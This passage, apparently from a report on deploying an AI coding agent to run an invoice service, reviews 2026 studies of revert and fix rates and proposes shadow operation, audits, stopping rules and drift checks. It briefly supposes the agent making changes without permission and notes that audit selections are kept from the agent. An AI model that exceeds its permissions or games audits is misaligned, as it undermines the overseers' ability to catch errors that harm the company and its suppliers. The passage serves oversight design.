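Agents do better in studies of *reverts*, where developers undo a change completely. In *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), developers reverted changes by OpenAI's Codex within 90 days about half as often as human changes, and changes by the agent Devin about 1.3 times as often as human changes. The other three agents' revert rates were no different from people's. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that reverts were 32% less common for Claude Code than for people and 34% more common for OpenHands. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (2026) reports that AI-generated code had about 1.3 times as many build failures as human code but only 0.9 times as many reverts.

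These results don't necessarily conflict, since many faults need a small fix and few need a full revert. Reverts are also a weak measure of harm. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) found that the share of changes reverted at one company fell slightly as it automated code review, but notes that developers may use AI for safer changes and that reverts miss many defects and incidents. Counting fixes also misses faults that nobody notices.

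Takerngsaksiri and colleagues studied changes made from December 2024 to July 2025, so current agents may do better. None of these studies measures agents that run a live service unattended. As a rough guide, if 4.5% of an agent's changes needed a fix and the agent changed the invoice service every week, the chance of at least one faulty change in a year would be about 91%. The company should therefore plan for a faulty change even if the service has passed every test before release.

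### Shadow operation

In *shadow operation*, the new service handles real inputs alongside the existing process, but nobody acts on its results. The invoice service would receive a copy of every email and write to a separate database, while the clerks carried on as before.

The earlier sample suggested serious errors in about 4% of unusual invoices, so the company would probably keep sending those to clerks. The test should then cover all of the roughly 9,000 invoices a month that the service would enter without help, including unusual ones it mistakes for standard ones. Clerks already enter these invoices, so comparing their entries with the service's adds little cost beyond settling disagreements and checking a few hundred randomly chosen cases where they agree.

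The company could decide in advance to go ahead if the month produces no more than three serious errors. Three is the most errors in 9,000 that would still rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. A service with a true error rate of 1 in 10,000 would pass about 99% of the time, while one with a rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass only about 2% of the time. If the agent changes the reading program during the month, the count restarts.

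Shadow operation can't show how suppliers and clerks respond to the service's mistakes, or how the agent behaves when people depend on the system it is repairing.

### Partial release, audits and a stopping rule

The company could next let the service enter a random 10% of these invoices for real, with clerks checking every entry before payment. After a month the service could enter half of them, and after another month all of them. Once it enters half, *random audits* would replace the full check. Each week a clerk would label 150 random entries without seeing the service's answers. The agent shouldn't know which entries the clerk will choose.

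Suppose that the service normally makes some kind of error in 1% of these invoices. The rules, again fixed in advance, could be:

- If a weekly audit finds six or more errors, the service returns to shadow operation and the clerks take over.
- If four weekly audits together find 12 or more errors, the same happens.
- If anyone finds a serious error, the company holds payments until it knows the cause and which other invoices it affects.
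- If the agent changes something without permission, it loses the ability to make changes until people have reviewed the case.
- The service moves to a larger share only after four weeks without any of these events.

At the normal error rate, the weekly rule would raise a false alarm about once every four and a half years. If the rate jumped to 5%, the rule would stop the service within one week 77% of the time, and within two weeks about 95% of the time. If the rate rose only to 2%, the rule would have just an 8% chance of catching the rise each week. The four-week rule would have a 54% chance of catching it in each full four-week period, but would add another false alarm about every four years.

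The audits are too small to prove that serious errors remain rare. Collecting the 3,000 clean entries needed would take 20 weeks, and the program couldn't change during that time. The audits are mainly useful for catching a large deterioration before it does much damage.

Before the partial release, the company should also rehearse withdrawal to check that it works. It should keep the previous version of the program and enough clerks who still know the old process. Going back to the previous version won't recover money already paid to the wrong supplier, so a short delay before large payments may help more than a faster rollback.

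### Drift and late outcomes

Even if nobody changes the program, its error rate can change because the invoices change, which is called *drift*. For example, a large supplier may adopt a new layout, or the company may start buying abroad. Warning signs include a change in the share of invoices the service marks as doubtful, or in the number it receives from each supplier. But if the service misreads a new layout without marking those invoices as doubtful, neither sign may appear, so the random audits still matter.

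To detect an unannounced model change, the company could also run the same 200 old invoices through the service every day and look for unusual differences in the output. The invoices would no longer be held out, so this check would serve only as an alarm.

Some errors take weeks to discover. A supplier whose invoice went missing may not send a reminder until the due date has passed, and an overpayment may go unnoticed until the accountants check the books at year end. Counting only known errors therefore makes the latest month look better than it is.

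The same problem appears in the field studies. In the data from Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, half of the fixes made within 30 days came in the first week, so a one-week trial would have missed the other half. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found only limited differences between AI-involved and human code after seven days, but pronounced differences over longer periods.

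The company should therefore compare months by the errors known at the same point after each month ends, such as 60 days. When a late complaint reveals an error, someone should check whether the audits covered that type of invoice and whether the clerk had marked a similar entry as correct. If the clerk had, the audit has been missing errors, and the company should recheck its past samples before letting the service handle more invoices.
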